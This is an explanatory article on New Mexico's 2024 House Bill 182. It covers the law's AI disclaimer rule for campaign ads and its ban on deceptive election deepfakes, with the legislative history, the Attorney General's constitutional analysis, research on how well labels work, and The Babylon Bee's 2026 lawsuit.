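# New Mexico's House Bill 182 (2024): AI disclaimers in campaign ads and the ban on election deepfakes

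## What is House Bill 182, and how did it become law?

House Bill 182 is a 2024 New Mexico law on artificial intelligence in election campaigns. Anyone who creates or buys a political advertisement must include a disclaimer with fixed wording if it uses AI to show a real person, without that person's consent, saying or doing something they did not. The law also makes it a crime to distribute such material with intent to mislead voters, without the disclaimer, in the ninety days before an election.

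This material is commonly called "deepfakes", which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Legislators added the new rules to the Campaign Reporting Act, the state's campaign finance and disclosure statute. The Act already required anyone who spends more than $1,000 on campaign advertisements to name in them whoever authorised and paid for them. The State Ethics Commission, an independent seven-member agency, brings civil actions under the Act. According to *Governor signs legislation creating independent ethics commission* (New Mexico Governor's Office, 2019), voters approved the idea of the commission in 2018, and Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham signed the bill establishing it the next spring.

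Requiring certain statements in political advertisements raises a question under the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution. Two court tests are relevant. Strict scrutiny, the more demanding, requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Exacting scrutiny, which courts use for disclosure rules, requires a substantial relation to an important interest, and narrow tailoring. The dispute reached federal court in August 2026, when Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a legal advocacy group, sought an order to stop New Mexico from enforcing the disclaimer against The Babylon Bee, a satirical website. Legislators had heard a warning about such a challenge two and a half years earlier.

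### The case for a disclaimer

House Majority Leader Gail Chasey, Representative Charlotte Little and Senator Katy Duhigg, all Albuquerque Democrats, sponsored the bill. They introduced it on 22 January 2024, in a thirty-day session that ended on 15 February.

The Secretary of State's office, which oversees New Mexico's elections, backed the bill from the start. Its legislative director, Bachman (2024), gave legislators two recent examples of AI-generated voices in *Agency Bill Analysis*. In 2023, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign released an advertisement in which a voice imitating Donald Trump read out social media posts. In January 2024, a robocall imitating Joe Biden discouraged New Hampshire voters from taking part in the state's presidential primary. Neither included a disclosure that AI had produced the voice. However, the bill would not have reached either case, because both involved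 a presidential race and the Campaign Reporting Act's definition of "election" excludes federal contests.

The House Government, Elections and Indian Affairs Committee held the first hearing on 31 January, which Fisher (2024) covered for the news site Source NM in *N.M. House panel wants disclaimers on AI and deepfakes in political campaigns*. Chasey argued for the bill on grounds of transparency, saying the public should know what it is looking at when a campaign uses the technology. Melanie Moses, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, told members that the tools were freely available and that she herself would struggle to tell a fabricated image or recording from a real one. Craig Holman, a lobbyist for the consumer group Public Citizen, said the states had to act because the federal government was so slow, and expected 2024 to be "the first really serious deepfake election".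 He counted only five states that had transparency rules for deepfakes at the time.

William Rehm, an Albuquerque Republican, agreed that the problem needed a solution but thought this one far too broad. He objected that a campaign would have to disclose using AI to tweak the background of a logo, and that "almost any mailer that we generate would have to have some disclaimer". Moses replied that a simple logo couldn't possibly require one. The text then before the committee supported Rehm's reading, because it required a disclaimer on any advertisement "generated in whole or in part by using artificial intelligence", with no exception for trivial uses. The committee still passed the bill 7-2.

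### What the Judiciary Committee changed

On 8 February the House Judiciary Committee replaced the bill with its own version, known as a committee substitute. The title of the January text, the New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 182* (2024), refers to advertisements "generated by using artificial intelligence". The title of the New Mexico Legislature's *House Judiciary Committee Substitute for House Bill 182* (2024) refers instead to advertisements "containing materially deceptive media", the Act's term for what the law covers. The new wording excluded Rehm's logo, because it depicts nobody. The committee also rewrote much of the body of the bill.

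| Provision | Bill as introduced | Judiciary Committee substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertisements that need a disclaimer | Any that AI generated in whole or in part | Those that contain materially deceptive media |
| Materially deceptive media | AI-made; shows conduct or speech that did not happen; a reasonable viewer or listener would believe it | AI-made; shows conduct or speech that did not happen; published without the depicted person's consent |
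| Wording of the disclaimer | Any wording that discloses the use of AI | "This [image, video or audio] has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" |
| Disclaimer in audio advertisements | At least four seconds, at the beginning or the end | At the beginning and the end, and at least every two minutes in longer recordings |
| Satirical advertisements | Exempt | Exempt only with a disclaimer |
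| Stations paid to broadcast an advertisement | Exempt | Exempt if they gave the buyer matching disclaimer requirements |
| Edited versions of genuine media, under the criminal provision | A citation to the original could serve as the disclaimer | No such alternative |
| Repeat offence | Felony within five years of an earlier conviction; up to five years in prison, a $1,000 fine or both | Fourth-degree felony on a second conviction, with no five-year limit |

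The substitute widened the definition of materially deceptive media to include crude fakes that would fool nobody, which the January text had excluded, but it exempted depictions published with the agreement of the person shown. The change mainly affects the disclaimer on advertisements, because the crime still requires that the distributor know the depiction is false and intend to change votes by misleading people, and that the distribution be reasonably likely to do so. An obvious joke would rarely meet those conditions.

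Satire lost the most protection as the bill changed. At the January hearing, Chasey's chief of staff, Alisa Lauer, assured the committee that the bill exempted parody and satire, which was true at the time. Eight days later, the exemption covered only satirical advertisements that carried the disclaimer, so in practice it exempted nothing.

The substitute clarified how the bill applies to online platforms. The January text referred to websites and periodicals that "routinely" carry news of general interest, which left it uncertain whether a site like Reddit counted. The substitute added internet forums, message boards and applications. A platform isn't liable for a missing disclaimer if it can show that it has disclaimer requirements consistent with the law and gave them to the ad's buyer. Chasey told the House that this change followed a conversation with Google representatives, according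 to a Source NM report in The Durango Herald. The same report described the committee as having narrowed the crime to exclude media coverage of fake ads, but the substitute contains no such limit. Its exemptions for broadcasters and platforms apply only to the disclaimer rule, and the criminal section's only exemption is for material that carries the disclaimer.

### The legal warnings

Kelly and Moffatt (2024), two assistant attorneys general, reviewed the January text for the New Mexico Department of Justice in *Agency Bill Analysis*, a staff analysis dated 29 January that carried no official weight. They noted that someone might challenge the bill as an infringement of political speech, but they thought the disclaimers were defensible. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the US Supreme Court had upheld disclaimer and disclosure rules for political advertising because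 such rules are substantially related to a sufficiently important government interest and do not prevent anyone from speaking. Kelly and Moffatt reasoned that a label saying that AI made an advertisement would arguably give voters factual information and prevent confusion, and that it restricts speech less than broader regulation would.

They defended the disclaimers but did not address whether the criminal ban would survive a free-speech challenge. They noted that direct evidence of a distributor's intent to change votes by deception could be hard to get, so prosecutors might have to rely on circumstantial evidence. In *Agency Bill Analysis*, written for the Department of Information Technology, Sambandam (2024) added that proving the use of AI might take expert help and forensic tools that were still evolving.

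Those analyses addressed a bill with a reasonable-viewer test and a real exemption for satire, both of which the Judiciary Committee removed. In *Fiscal Impact Report*, Hilla (2024), the Legislative Finance Committee's analyst, assessed the substitute bill the day after the Judiciary Committee adopted it. On free speech, however, she repeated the Department of Justice's one-line warning and referred readers to the earlier analysis for more. Legislators therefore voted on the new definition without a published legal assessment of it from the agencies. Most of Hilla's report concerns the bill's cost, which she put at up to about $87,000 over three years. Nearly all of that was for incarceration, which she considered unlikely.

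### The votes and the lost emergency clause

The House debated the substitute for about an hour on the night of 12 February. James Townsend, a Republican from Artesia, asked whether it would be easier to keep AI out of campaign advertisements altogether. Chasey answered that a ban would violate the First Amendment, whereas the bill let people publish what they liked with a label: "We're not saying you can't say it." Townsend saw "a very slippery slope" for anyone who uses material from the web. He also predicted that most disputes would outlast the election, so "the damage will be done" before anyone ruled on them. Labelling does not answer that second objection, because the person most willing to deceive voters in the last week of a campaign is also the least likely to add a disclaimer.

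The House passed the bill 38-28. "Voters should feel confident in what is real and what is fake," Chasey said in the New Mexico House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Require Identification of AI-Generated Campaign Materials* (2024). LegiScan's *NM HB182* (2024) shows that the bill reached the Senate Judiciary Committee on 13 February and cleared both the committee and the full Senate on 14 February, the day before the session ended. The Senate vote was 25-14.

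No Republican in either chamber voted for the bill. FastDemocracy's *Election Changes* (2024) lists 38 House members and 25 senators as voting yes, all of them Democrats. At least three of the 28 House members who voted no must also have been Democrats, since Republicans held only 25 of the 70 seats. KRWG's *How Southern New Mexico lawmakers voted in 2024* (2024) records a party-line split among lawmakers from the south of the state, with twelve Democrats in favour, six Republicans against and one Democratic senator absent.

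The bill passed too narrowly to take effect immediately. Both versions ended with an emergency clause, a declaration that public peace, health and safety require a law to take effect at once. Under the New Mexico Constitution, such a clause works only if two-thirds of each chamber vote for the bill. In the House that meant at least 44 of the 66 votes cast, and the bill got 38. The clause was gone by the time the bill reached the Senate floor. The New Mexico State Senate's *Official Roll Call* (2024) describes the measure as "without emergency clause". The Senate would also have fallen short, by one vote even counting only the members who voted.

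Acts with an emergency clause took effect that year when the governor signed them, and other acts took effect on 15 May unless they set their own date, according to the New Mexico Legislative Council Service's *Highlights of the Fifty-Sixth Legislature, Second Session, 2024* (2024). Lujan Grisham signed HB 182 on 5 March, and the ninety-day period before the 4 June primary began the next day. The emergency clause would have put the criminal ban in force for that whole period, but without it the ban covered only the last twenty days, starting about a week after early voting began.

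### The governor's doubts and the 2024 primary

Lujan Grisham signed the bill despite misgivings. In a signing message that Fisher (2024) quoted for Source NM, the governor called it vital to prevent the use of AI "to deceive voters and disrupt democracy", especially with elections later in the year. But she also wrote that "portions of this legislation are ambiguous and may pose legal issues". After the bill passed, the Commission had told her office that it was worried about enforceability. Lujan Grisham blamed the Legislative Finance Committee, which she said had "failed to request the Commission's input during the session". Her claim is consistent with Hilla's report, which lists six agencies that supplied analysis, including the Corrections Department and the state's broadband office, but not the Commission, the body mainly responsible for enforcing the Act.

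The governor promised to ask the Attorney General for an official opinion. Secretary of State Maggie Toulouse Oliver expressed no reservations. She thanked the governor in her office's *Secretary of State Responds to Priority Election Bills Becoming Law* (2024) and grouped the law with two others that she said would build confidence in the democratic process.

The primary was the first election under the new rule, and Attorney General Raúl Torrez's opinion had still not appeared during early voting, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *New AI disclosure rule in effect for primary election*. Torrez did not issue it until July 2025, well after the November general election. The Albuquerque Journal could also have misled readers about what the law covered. It included in the definition of materially deceptive media a requirement that an association with more than $5,000 in contributions or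 independent expenditures had made it. The definition has no such requirement, and the figure comes from the Act's separate definition of a political committee.

The Secretary of State's office had been planning a public education campaign on AI and false election information since at least January, before the bill had its first hearing. Spokesperson Alex Curtas told Fisher that the campaign would supplement the law, which deals with the content of advertisements, by teaching voters how people might misuse AI in an election. The office hired Esparza Advertising, an Albuquerque firm, and met with it in the second week of March to settle the strategy. They planned radio, television, billboard and digital advertisements across the state, focusing on rural communities, and meant to start before the law took effect on 15 May.

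## What must carry a disclaimer, and what is banned?

The law has a disclaimer rule for advertisements, which applies all year, and a distribution ban, which applies only in the ninety days before an election. The two rules share a definition and a label but apply to different people and material.

### Materially deceptive media

Both rules cover only "materially deceptive media". An image, video or audio recording has to meet three conditions to count:

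1. It shows a person doing or saying something that the person did not do or say.
2. Someone published or distributed it to the public without that person's consent.
3. Someone produced it wholly or partly with artificial intelligence.

The definition doesn't cover written text, so a mailer that only prints an invented quotation doesn't qualify, even if a chatbot wrote it. The person shown must be identifiable from an image, likeness or voice, according to the definitions on Counsel Stack, a legal database, so a synthetic crowd of voters who don't exist wouldn't qualify either. The person doesn't have to be a candidate, so a fabricated clip of a film star endorsing someone for governor would meet the definition.

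The first condition is hard to apply when a fake recording uses a person's real words. The 2023 DeSantis advertisement used an imitation of Donald Trump's voice to read posts that Trump had written but never spoken. The definition doesn't settle whether "speech" means the message or the act of saying it aloud, so it is unclear whether Trump "engaged" in that speech.

The consent condition leaves a large gap. A campaign can publish AI footage of its own candidate comforting flood victims the candidate never met, without a label. Attorney General Torrez (2025), in *Facial Constitutionality of HB 182*, considered the gap deliberate. On his reading, legislators wanted to stop portrayals that the person shown had not approved, rather than all deceptive advertising. He added that a portrayal made with consent is less likely to mislead voters about the person's views. That is reasonable for a speech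 the candidate has adopted, but less so for the flood footage, which shows an event that never happened even if the candidate consented to it.

For the third condition, the Act defines artificial intelligence as a computer system that "uses input data to emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" and so generates synthetic content. Opponents of the bill had asked whether this covered Snapchat, Instagram and Photoshop. Torrez answered that an ordinary reader would understand it to mean generative AI that can produce realistic deepfakes. His answer helps clarify what AI means, but not how much of it a video must contain. The Babylon Bee's *Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Supporting Memorandum* (2026) gives the example of a candidate's picture with an AI-generated landscape behind it, and asks whether AI must have created the false conduct itself or whether adding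 a border is enough. Read literally, the definition covers a scene that someone faked by hand and then decorated with AI, but not a genuine, unaltered speech with an AI border, because the candidate really gave the speech.

### The disclaimer rule

The disclaimer rule applies to anyone who "creates, produces or purchases" an advertisement containing materially deceptive media. Under the Act, an advertisement is any communication to the public, in print, on the air or online, that refers to a candidate or a ballot question, except news stories and editorials. An unpaid social media post can therefore be an advertisement.

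A "candidate" is someone who seeks or considers an office in an election that the Act covers, and who has either filed for that office or raised or spent a set amount towards it. "Election" means a primary, general or statewide special election, including county and judicial retention elections, so the rule covers races for governor, the legislature and county commission. The definition "excludes federal, municipal, school board and special district elections".

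These definitions cover satire such as The Babylon Bee's mock travel advertisement for New Mexico. In the video, an AI-generated David Thomson, a state Supreme Court justice who was on the November 2026 ballot, announces that the court rules against the First Amendment, the Second, and "any other amendment that lets people do things". The Bee accepts that the video breaks the disclaimer rule, since it refers to a candidate, shows Thomson saying what he never said, and has no label. The rule applies whether or not The Bee meant to fool anyone or could have.

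The AI disclaimer requirement, in Subsection D, has no minimum spending threshold, though some summaries wrongly include one. National Law Review's *NEW MEXICO AI LAW* applies the requirement to "any political advertisement exceeding $1,000 in expenditure". That threshold belongs to the older rule on naming who paid, in Subsection A of the same section. The exemption for bumper stickers, pins and skywriting also applies only to Subsection A, so on its face the law requires the AI disclaimer even on a campaign button.

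The label must read "This [image, video or audio] has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", using each term that describes the media. It has to be clear and conspicuous, and to appear in every language used in the advertisement. Counsel Stack also reproduces the rules for each format:

- On an image, the text must be easily readable.
- On a video, it must be easily readable and stay on screen throughout.
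- In an audio recording, a speaker must read it clearly at the beginning and the end, and at least every two minutes in a recording longer than two minutes.
- Mixed media must have a disclaimer in the proper form for each kind of media used.

The mixed-media requirement could be burdensome for television ads. A typical campaign spot has both pictures and sound, so it would seem to need the text on screen throughout and the spoken version at the start and end. The disclaimer takes about four seconds to say, so two readings would fill roughly a quarter of a thirty-second ad.

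Broadcasters have two exceptions. A station may show an unlabelled advertisement in a genuine news programme if it makes clear that AI generated the advertisement and that it doesn't accurately show what the person said or did. A presenter can say this in passing, without the fixed wording. The second exception covers paid advertisements and protects a station that gave the buyer disclaimer requirements that match the law's. Online platforms and newspapers have the same protection. This exception doesn't cover ordinary free posts, because nobody pays to distribute them, but a platform that only hosts such a post falls outside the rule because it hasn't created, produced or purchased it.

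The satire exception adds nothing because it requires the same disclaimer, as Torrez also observed. He presumed that legislators meant satirists to label their work like everyone else, and concluded that this requirement was probably unconstitutional.

### The distribution ban

The second rule concerns whoever spreads the material, whether or not they made it. New Mexico Statutes' *Prohibited use of materially deceptive media* (2024) sets out what makes distribution a violation, and every element has to be present:

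- The distributor knows that the material falsely represents the person shown.
- The distribution takes place within ninety days before an election.
- The distributor intends to alter how people vote by misleading them into believing that the person really did or said what is shown.
- The distribution is reasonably likely to have that result.

Agreeing with someone else to distribute the material also counts, so the ban covers a consultant who hires a firm to send out a fake robocall. But a voter who shares a deepfake believing it is real commits no violation. Prosecutors only have to show that the distribution was reasonably likely to make people change their votes, not that anyone did.

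Unlike the disclaimer rule, the ban isn't limited to advertisements or to candidates. For example, a fabricated video of a county clerk announcing that a polling station has closed doesn't need a disclaimer, because it mentions no candidate or ballot question. But the ban applies if the person who spreads the video knows it is false and wants to keep voters away.

The ban has no exceptions for news, platforms or satire, but the intent requirement excludes most of the cases those exceptions would cover. A station that broadcasts a deepfake to expose it knows the material is false but is trying to inform viewers. A platform usually doesn't know what a given video shows, and even after a complaint it would rarely intend to change votes by deception.

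The ban does not apply to a deepfake that carries the same disclaimer. If the disclaimer is clear and conspicuous, even someone who hopes viewers will overlook it has not violated the ban. The person shown could still sue for defamation, since both rules leave other legal claims intact.

### One video under both rules

Suppose someone uses AI to make a convincing video in which a candidate for governor admits to taking bribes. They post it without a label 45 days before the general election (19 September in 2026), knowing it is false and hoping to make the candidate lose votes. Each later row of the table changes one fact.

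| Version of the video | Disclaimer rule | Distribution ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As described | Violated | Violated |
| It has the required label | Satisfied | Does not apply |
| The candidate consented to it | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| The maker edited it without AI | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| The maker posted it 120 days before | Violated | Does not apply |
| It is an obvious parody | Violated | Does not apply, because it is not likely to mislead |
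| It shows a candidate for mayor | Does not apply | Does not apply if aimed only at the mayoral race |
| It shows a candidate for the US Senate | Does not apply | Probably does not apply |

The answer for the edited video may seem odd, since a skilled editor can do as much damage without AI. The Bee makes the same point in its motion, noting that decades-old digital tools could already produce realistic fakes.

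A video posted 120 days before the election could still fall under the ban, which depends on when the distribution "occurs". Someone who reposted the video in September would be distributing it within ninety days of the election, but it is less clear whether the original maker would be doing so by leaving it online.

For the mayor and the senator, the disclaimer rule would apply if the video also referred to a candidate or ballot question that the Act covers. The ban is harder to apply to the senator, because New Mexicans vote for state and federal offices on the same ballot. It requires an intent to change how people vote "in an election", a term defined to include general elections but exclude federal ones. A deepfake aimed only at the Senate race would therefore fall under the ban if the whole ballot is one election, but not if each contest is its own election. Treating each contest separately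 seems the better reading, since every general election ballot includes a race for Congress and excluding federal elections would otherwise have very little effect in November. Courts also tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

That reasoning is weaker for a deepfake meant to keep people from voting. Voters who stay home because of a false video about the Senate race also don't vote for governor or county commissioner. Someone who intended that result would have intended to alter voting in contests that the Act does cover.

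Federal law does not yet regulate AI in political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a June alert from the law firm Wiley. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) reports that in October, Congresswoman Shontel Brown proposed requiring a disclaimer or an "AI" symbol on simulated or altered video and audio of candidates.

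### Do disclaimers inform voters?

Chasey argued for the bill by saying that voters should know what they are looking at. Experiments give that argument only limited support, and several suggest that a label mostly lowers people's opinions of whoever uses it.

In an early test in 2024, Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University showed participants two ads for invented candidates in county commission races, with Michigan's label, Florida's label or none, and varied the candidates' party. Brennen described the test in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). About 1,000 people took part, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. The labels lowered ratings of the candidates who used AI, but only slightly, partly because many viewers never noticed them. Ratings fell among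 viewers of the candidate's own party and for candidates with no party. The labels made no difference to viewers from the opposing party because they already had such a low opinion of the candidate.

In attack advertisements, a label lowered opinions of the attacker but did not change opinions of the target, which surprised Brennen. The harm to the attacker might deter a campaign from using AI in an attack, but the result provides no evidence that a label repairs the target's reputation.

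The label's wording also mattered. Michigan's label says that the video was "manipulated by technical means" and depicts speech or conduct "that did not occur". Florida's says that the video was created wholly or partly with generative AI. Viewers who saw Michigan's label tended to suspect ordinary video editing, as did viewers who saw no label. New Mexico's label combines Michigan's "manipulated" with Florida's explicit mention of AI, but it doesn't say that the events never happened. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein et al., 2025) distinguishes labels about how content was made from labels about the harm it might do. New Mexico's is the first kind, and a viewer could take it to mean that AI had only sharpened a genuine recording.

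A later study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) tested a disclaimer almost identical to New Mexico's, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. The foundation made two versions of an advertisement for a fictional mayoral candidate, using the same script but generating the candidate's voice and facial expressions with AI in one of them. Different groups watched each version with or without the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment. When the disclaimer appeared, approval fell sharply, although viewers paid closer attention. Trust fell even when the advertisement contained no AI. Larger type reduced trust more, but many viewers missed the smaller type.

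The AAPC's members are consultants who make political ads for a living, and its advocacy director used the findings to criticise state rules. Campaigns & Elections also doesn't give the sample size or say how far trust fell. Still, the fall in trust for the genuine version is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that viewers react to the warning itself as well as to what AI has done. New Mexico requires the text to be readable and stay on screen throughout, which should increase this effect by making people more likely to notice the warning.

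Labels seem to have less effect when the content is an argument about policy. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, a 2025 paper, researchers showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message on a policy such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human expert did, and gave the rest no label. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, yet the researchers found no evidence that the AI label made the message less persuasive. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people a news article about a proposed policy. An AI label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had few wider effects.

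These experiments used invented candidates or written policy arguments, so none tested whether a disclaimer stops viewers from believing a convincing deepfake of a politician they know, which is what New Mexico's law most needs to achieve. Even if a disclaimer does that, the deepfake might still damage the politician. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026) that people who see a public figure doing something bad "might still have negative emotions about them" after recognising that the footage is synthetic.

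Gueorguieva and colleagues ran AI detectors on text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office between 2023 and 2025. Detectable AI content rose significantly over the period, and campaigns often failed to disclose it. Much of that content would need no label in New Mexico, where the rule doesn't cover text or anything the person shown has agreed to. Overall, candidates in states with election deepfake laws did not use measurably less AI. Use in those states was modestly lower in federal races, but not in state or municipal ones. Even if the laws caused that difference, the study found no similar effect in state races, which New Mexico's law was written to cover.

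## Who can enforce the law, and is it constitutional?

The State Ethics Commission can bring civil cases under both rules, and state prosecutors can bring criminal ones. Private parties can sue only under the distribution ban, and only for an injunction, a court order to stop the distribution. A federal lawsuit over whether the First Amendment permits the disclaimer rule was still undecided in October 2026.

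### Civil penalties and criminal charges

The Commission can ask a state court for a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation and $20,000 in total. Each unlabelled advertisement that someone creates, produces or buys is a separate violation. The Commission can also seek an injunction, including one to prevent a future violation.

According to The Babylon Bee's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the Commission may investigate complaints from others, start its own or file a lawsuit. It needs five of its seven votes to start its own complaint and four for other enforcement decisions. Those four must include two members from each of the state's two largest parties, so neither party's appointees can pursue an opponent alone.

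Knowingly and willfully violating the distribution ban is a misdemeanor the first time and a fourth-degree felony the second. Under New Mexico's general sentencing law, a misdemeanor carries less than a year in county jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The basic sentence for a fourth-degree felony is eighteen months in prison, and a judge can add a fine of up to $5,000.

| Who can act | Disclaimer rule | Distribution ban |
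| --- | --- | --- |
| State Ethics Commission | Civil penalties and injunctions | Civil penalties and injunctions |
| Attorney General and district attorneys | Probably a misdemeanor charge, for a knowing and wilful violation | Misdemeanor charge, then felony charge; injunctions |
| The person falsely shown | Complaint to the Commission | Injunction |
| A candidate whom the distribution has injured or is likely to injure | Complaint to the Commission | Injunction |
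| An organisation representing voters whom the material is likely to mislead | Complaint to the Commission | Injunction |

The section containing the ban lists the last three, along with the prosecutors, as people who may enforce it, so the governor asked whether private groups could prosecute. Torrez (2025) concluded in *Opinion No. 2025-09* that they could not, because other New Mexico statutes allow only the Attorney General and district attorneys to represent the state in criminal cases, and the only remedy mentioned in the new section is an injunction. The list omits the Commission, but Torrez noted that legislators did not change the Commission's general power to seek civil penalties.

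It is less clear whether leaving off a disclaimer is a crime. Section 1-19-36 makes any knowing and wilful violation of the Campaign Reporting Act a misdemeanor, and the disclaimer rule is part of that Act. But the disclaimer rule refers only to civil penalties, and legislators wrote a separate crime for the distribution ban. They hardly needed to do that for a first offence if the general section already applied. The reading that leaving off a disclaimer is a crime still seems stronger, because the separate crime also makes a second offence a felony. Torrez did not address the question. It matters to The Bee, which has told a federal court that it knows about the disclaimer rule and will not comply.

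### The Attorney General's opinion

Most of Torrez's analysis depends on which First Amendment test applies. He acknowledged that laws restricting political speech normally face strict scrutiny and that a federal court had blocked a California law on election deepfakes. But he argued that New Mexico's law is different because it lets people publish whatever they like as long as they label it. He therefore followed *Citizens United* and applied exacting scrutiny.

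Torrez thought the disclaimer rule passed that test for ordinary advertisements. The state has an important interest in protecting voters from false information, and a label tells them something they can't learn by watching. He reasoned that true speech, the usual remedy for false speech, works less well when an average viewer can't tell that a depiction is false. He also considered the burden small, calling the disclaimer "brief, non-obtrusive, factual". That understates the burden on video, where the text has to stay on screen throughout.

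The comparison with *Citizens United* is also open to question. The disclaimers in that case identified who was responsible for an advertisement, while New Mexico's AI label describes the advertisement's content, which a speaker may have more reason to object to. In 2025 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind New Mexico's federal trial courts, upheld the Act's requirement to disclose the major funders of significant election advertisements. That decision helps the state defend rules about disclosing who paid, but it doesn't settle whether the state can require a statement about what an advertisement shows.

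The governor had also asked whether the definition of artificial intelligence was too vague. Torrez replied that someone who challenges a law on its face, before anyone has applied it, must usually show that it is vague in every application. Because this law affects speech, a challenger could also win by showing that it had a substantial number of unconstitutional applications relative to its legitimate ones. Torrez thought opponents had met neither test, because they had named some common apps but no specific unconstitutional uses of the definition.

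He defended the exemption for media made with the depicted person's consent by arguing that legislators may address part of a problem without addressing all of it. He relied on *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), in which the Supreme Court wrote that the First Amendment imposes no "underinclusiveness" limit. But the Court struck down the ordinance in that case because it singled out speech on particular subjects. The decision therefore does little to help the state if a court finds that the exemption favours one side of a political argument.

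Torrez defended the law except as applied to satire, where he thought the label requirement would probably fail the same exacting scrutiny. Satire by its nature is unlikely to mislead a reasonable viewer, so he found no substantial relation between the label and the state's interest.

The governor did not ask whether the distribution ban was constitutional, and Torrez did not analyse it separately. He treated it as another labelling requirement, since a disclaimer makes the distribution lawful. A court might be less willing to treat the ban that way because violating it can lead to prison.

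### The Babylon Bee's lawsuit

The Babylon Bee filed *The Babylon Bee v. Castillo* on 11 August 2026, a week after posting the mock travel advertisement with the AI-generated Justice Thomson. The case is a pre-enforcement challenge, meaning that the Bee sued before anyone had penalised it under the law. The defendants are the Commission's seven members, including its chair, the retired judge Celia Foy Castillo. The Bee wants the court to declare the disclaimer rule and the definitions behind it unconstitutional, both for its own work and for everyone else's. It does not challenge the distribution ban, which would rarely apply to its satire.

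Torrez had conceded only that the rule probably can't apply to satire. He defended it for other advertisements, and the larger dispute is over those. The Babylon Bee described the concession more broadly, telling the court that the Attorney General "has already admitted this law likely violates the First Amendment". A court that agreed with Torrez could protect The Bee while leaving the rest of the rule in force.

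The Bee argues that strict scrutiny applies to the whole disclaimer rule, partly because it forces people to speak. It relies on *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had gone to charity. The required statement was factual, but the Court held that it changed the content of the fundraisers' message. The Bee says the AI label does the same to a joke by giving it away at the start. Torrez would answer that election disclaimers are subject to a more lenient test under *Citizens United*, a decision that The Bee's motion does not discuss. The court will have to decide whether the AI label is more like the fundraisers' statement in *Riley* or the disclaimers in *Citizens United*.

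The argument about falsity may be harder for the state to answer. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, and a plurality rejected the idea that false statements have no First Amendment protection. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Kelly* (2021), the Tenth Circuit applied that decision to a Kansas law against gaining control of an animal facility by deception. It held that false speech loses protection only when it directly causes a legally recognised harm. New Mexico's disclaimer rule applies even if the depiction harms no one and no viewer is likely to believe it. The state can reply that Kansas banned the deception, while New Mexico only requires a label. Torrez cited *Alvarez* but did not discuss *Kelly*.

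The two sides also disagree about the exemption for media made with the depicted person's consent. Torrez saw it as protecting people from portrayals they had not approved. The Bee calls it viewpoint discrimination, because a campaign can publish flattering AI footage of its own candidate without a label, while critics who mock the same candidate with AI must add one. The exemption doesn't mention viewpoint, and a supporter who makes a flattering fake without the candidate's consent must label it too. But in practice, candidates will readily consent to flattering portrayals and almost never to mocking ones, so the labeling requirement falls mostly on critics.

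The Bee also objects to the exceptions for news stories and news broadcasts, which Torrez had no reason to consider. It says they favour established news organisations over satirists and leave the most trusted sources free to mislead people. The first complaint has some merit, but the second overlooks that news organisations usually show a deepfake to tell viewers about it.

Even under strict scrutiny, the state could win by showing that the rule was the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The Bee contends that the rule covers too much, because nobody has to intend or cause any deception, and too little, because it ignores fakes made without AI. It also proposes alternatives:

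- The state could publish corrections, including through a public database of deceptive media.
- It could teach voters how to recognise AI-generated content.
- It could rely on existing defamation law, which for public figures requires proof that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

The Babylon Bee alleges that state officials have not explored education or corrections. The Secretary of State's office planned an education campaign in 2024, which weakens that allegation but could also help The Bee, since it suggests the state considered education practical. None of the alternatives works quickly against a convincing fake released days before an election, but a disclaimer requirement doesn't help either if the deceiver omits the label.

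The Babylon Bee's vagueness claim differs from the one Torrez rejected. In its request for a preliminary injunction (a temporary order while the case continues), The Bee argues only that the law is vague as applied to its own work, so it does not need to show vagueness in every application. It says it can't tell how much AI a video must contain for the law to apply, or what counts as "easily readable" on screens ranging from phones to televisions. The point about AI is a fair criticism of the text, but it matters little for the Thomson video, which The Bee says violates the rule. The objection to "easily readable" seems weaker, because many disclosure rules use similar wording.

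The Bee and Torrez both conclude that satire needs no label, but for somewhat different reasons. Torrez thought that satire doesn't mislead. The Bee's complaint describes satire as convincing people that they are seeing something serious and then letting them laugh at their own gullibility. Someone who sees a few seconds of such a video on social media may scroll on before getting the joke. A state could argue that this brief deception justifies a label, although the Thomson clip is too absurd to test that argument well.

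The Bee also cites rulings against similar laws in California and Hawaii. *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes* (Charles, 2026) reports that in September a federal judge blocked Montana's law on undisclosed AI in political advertisements.

### What the Commission promised not to enforce

The Commission called the lawsuit "baseless" and told Fox News that it had never enforced the disclaimer requirement against political satire, according to The Washington Times (2026). The same article wrongly applied the satire exemption to the distribution ban.

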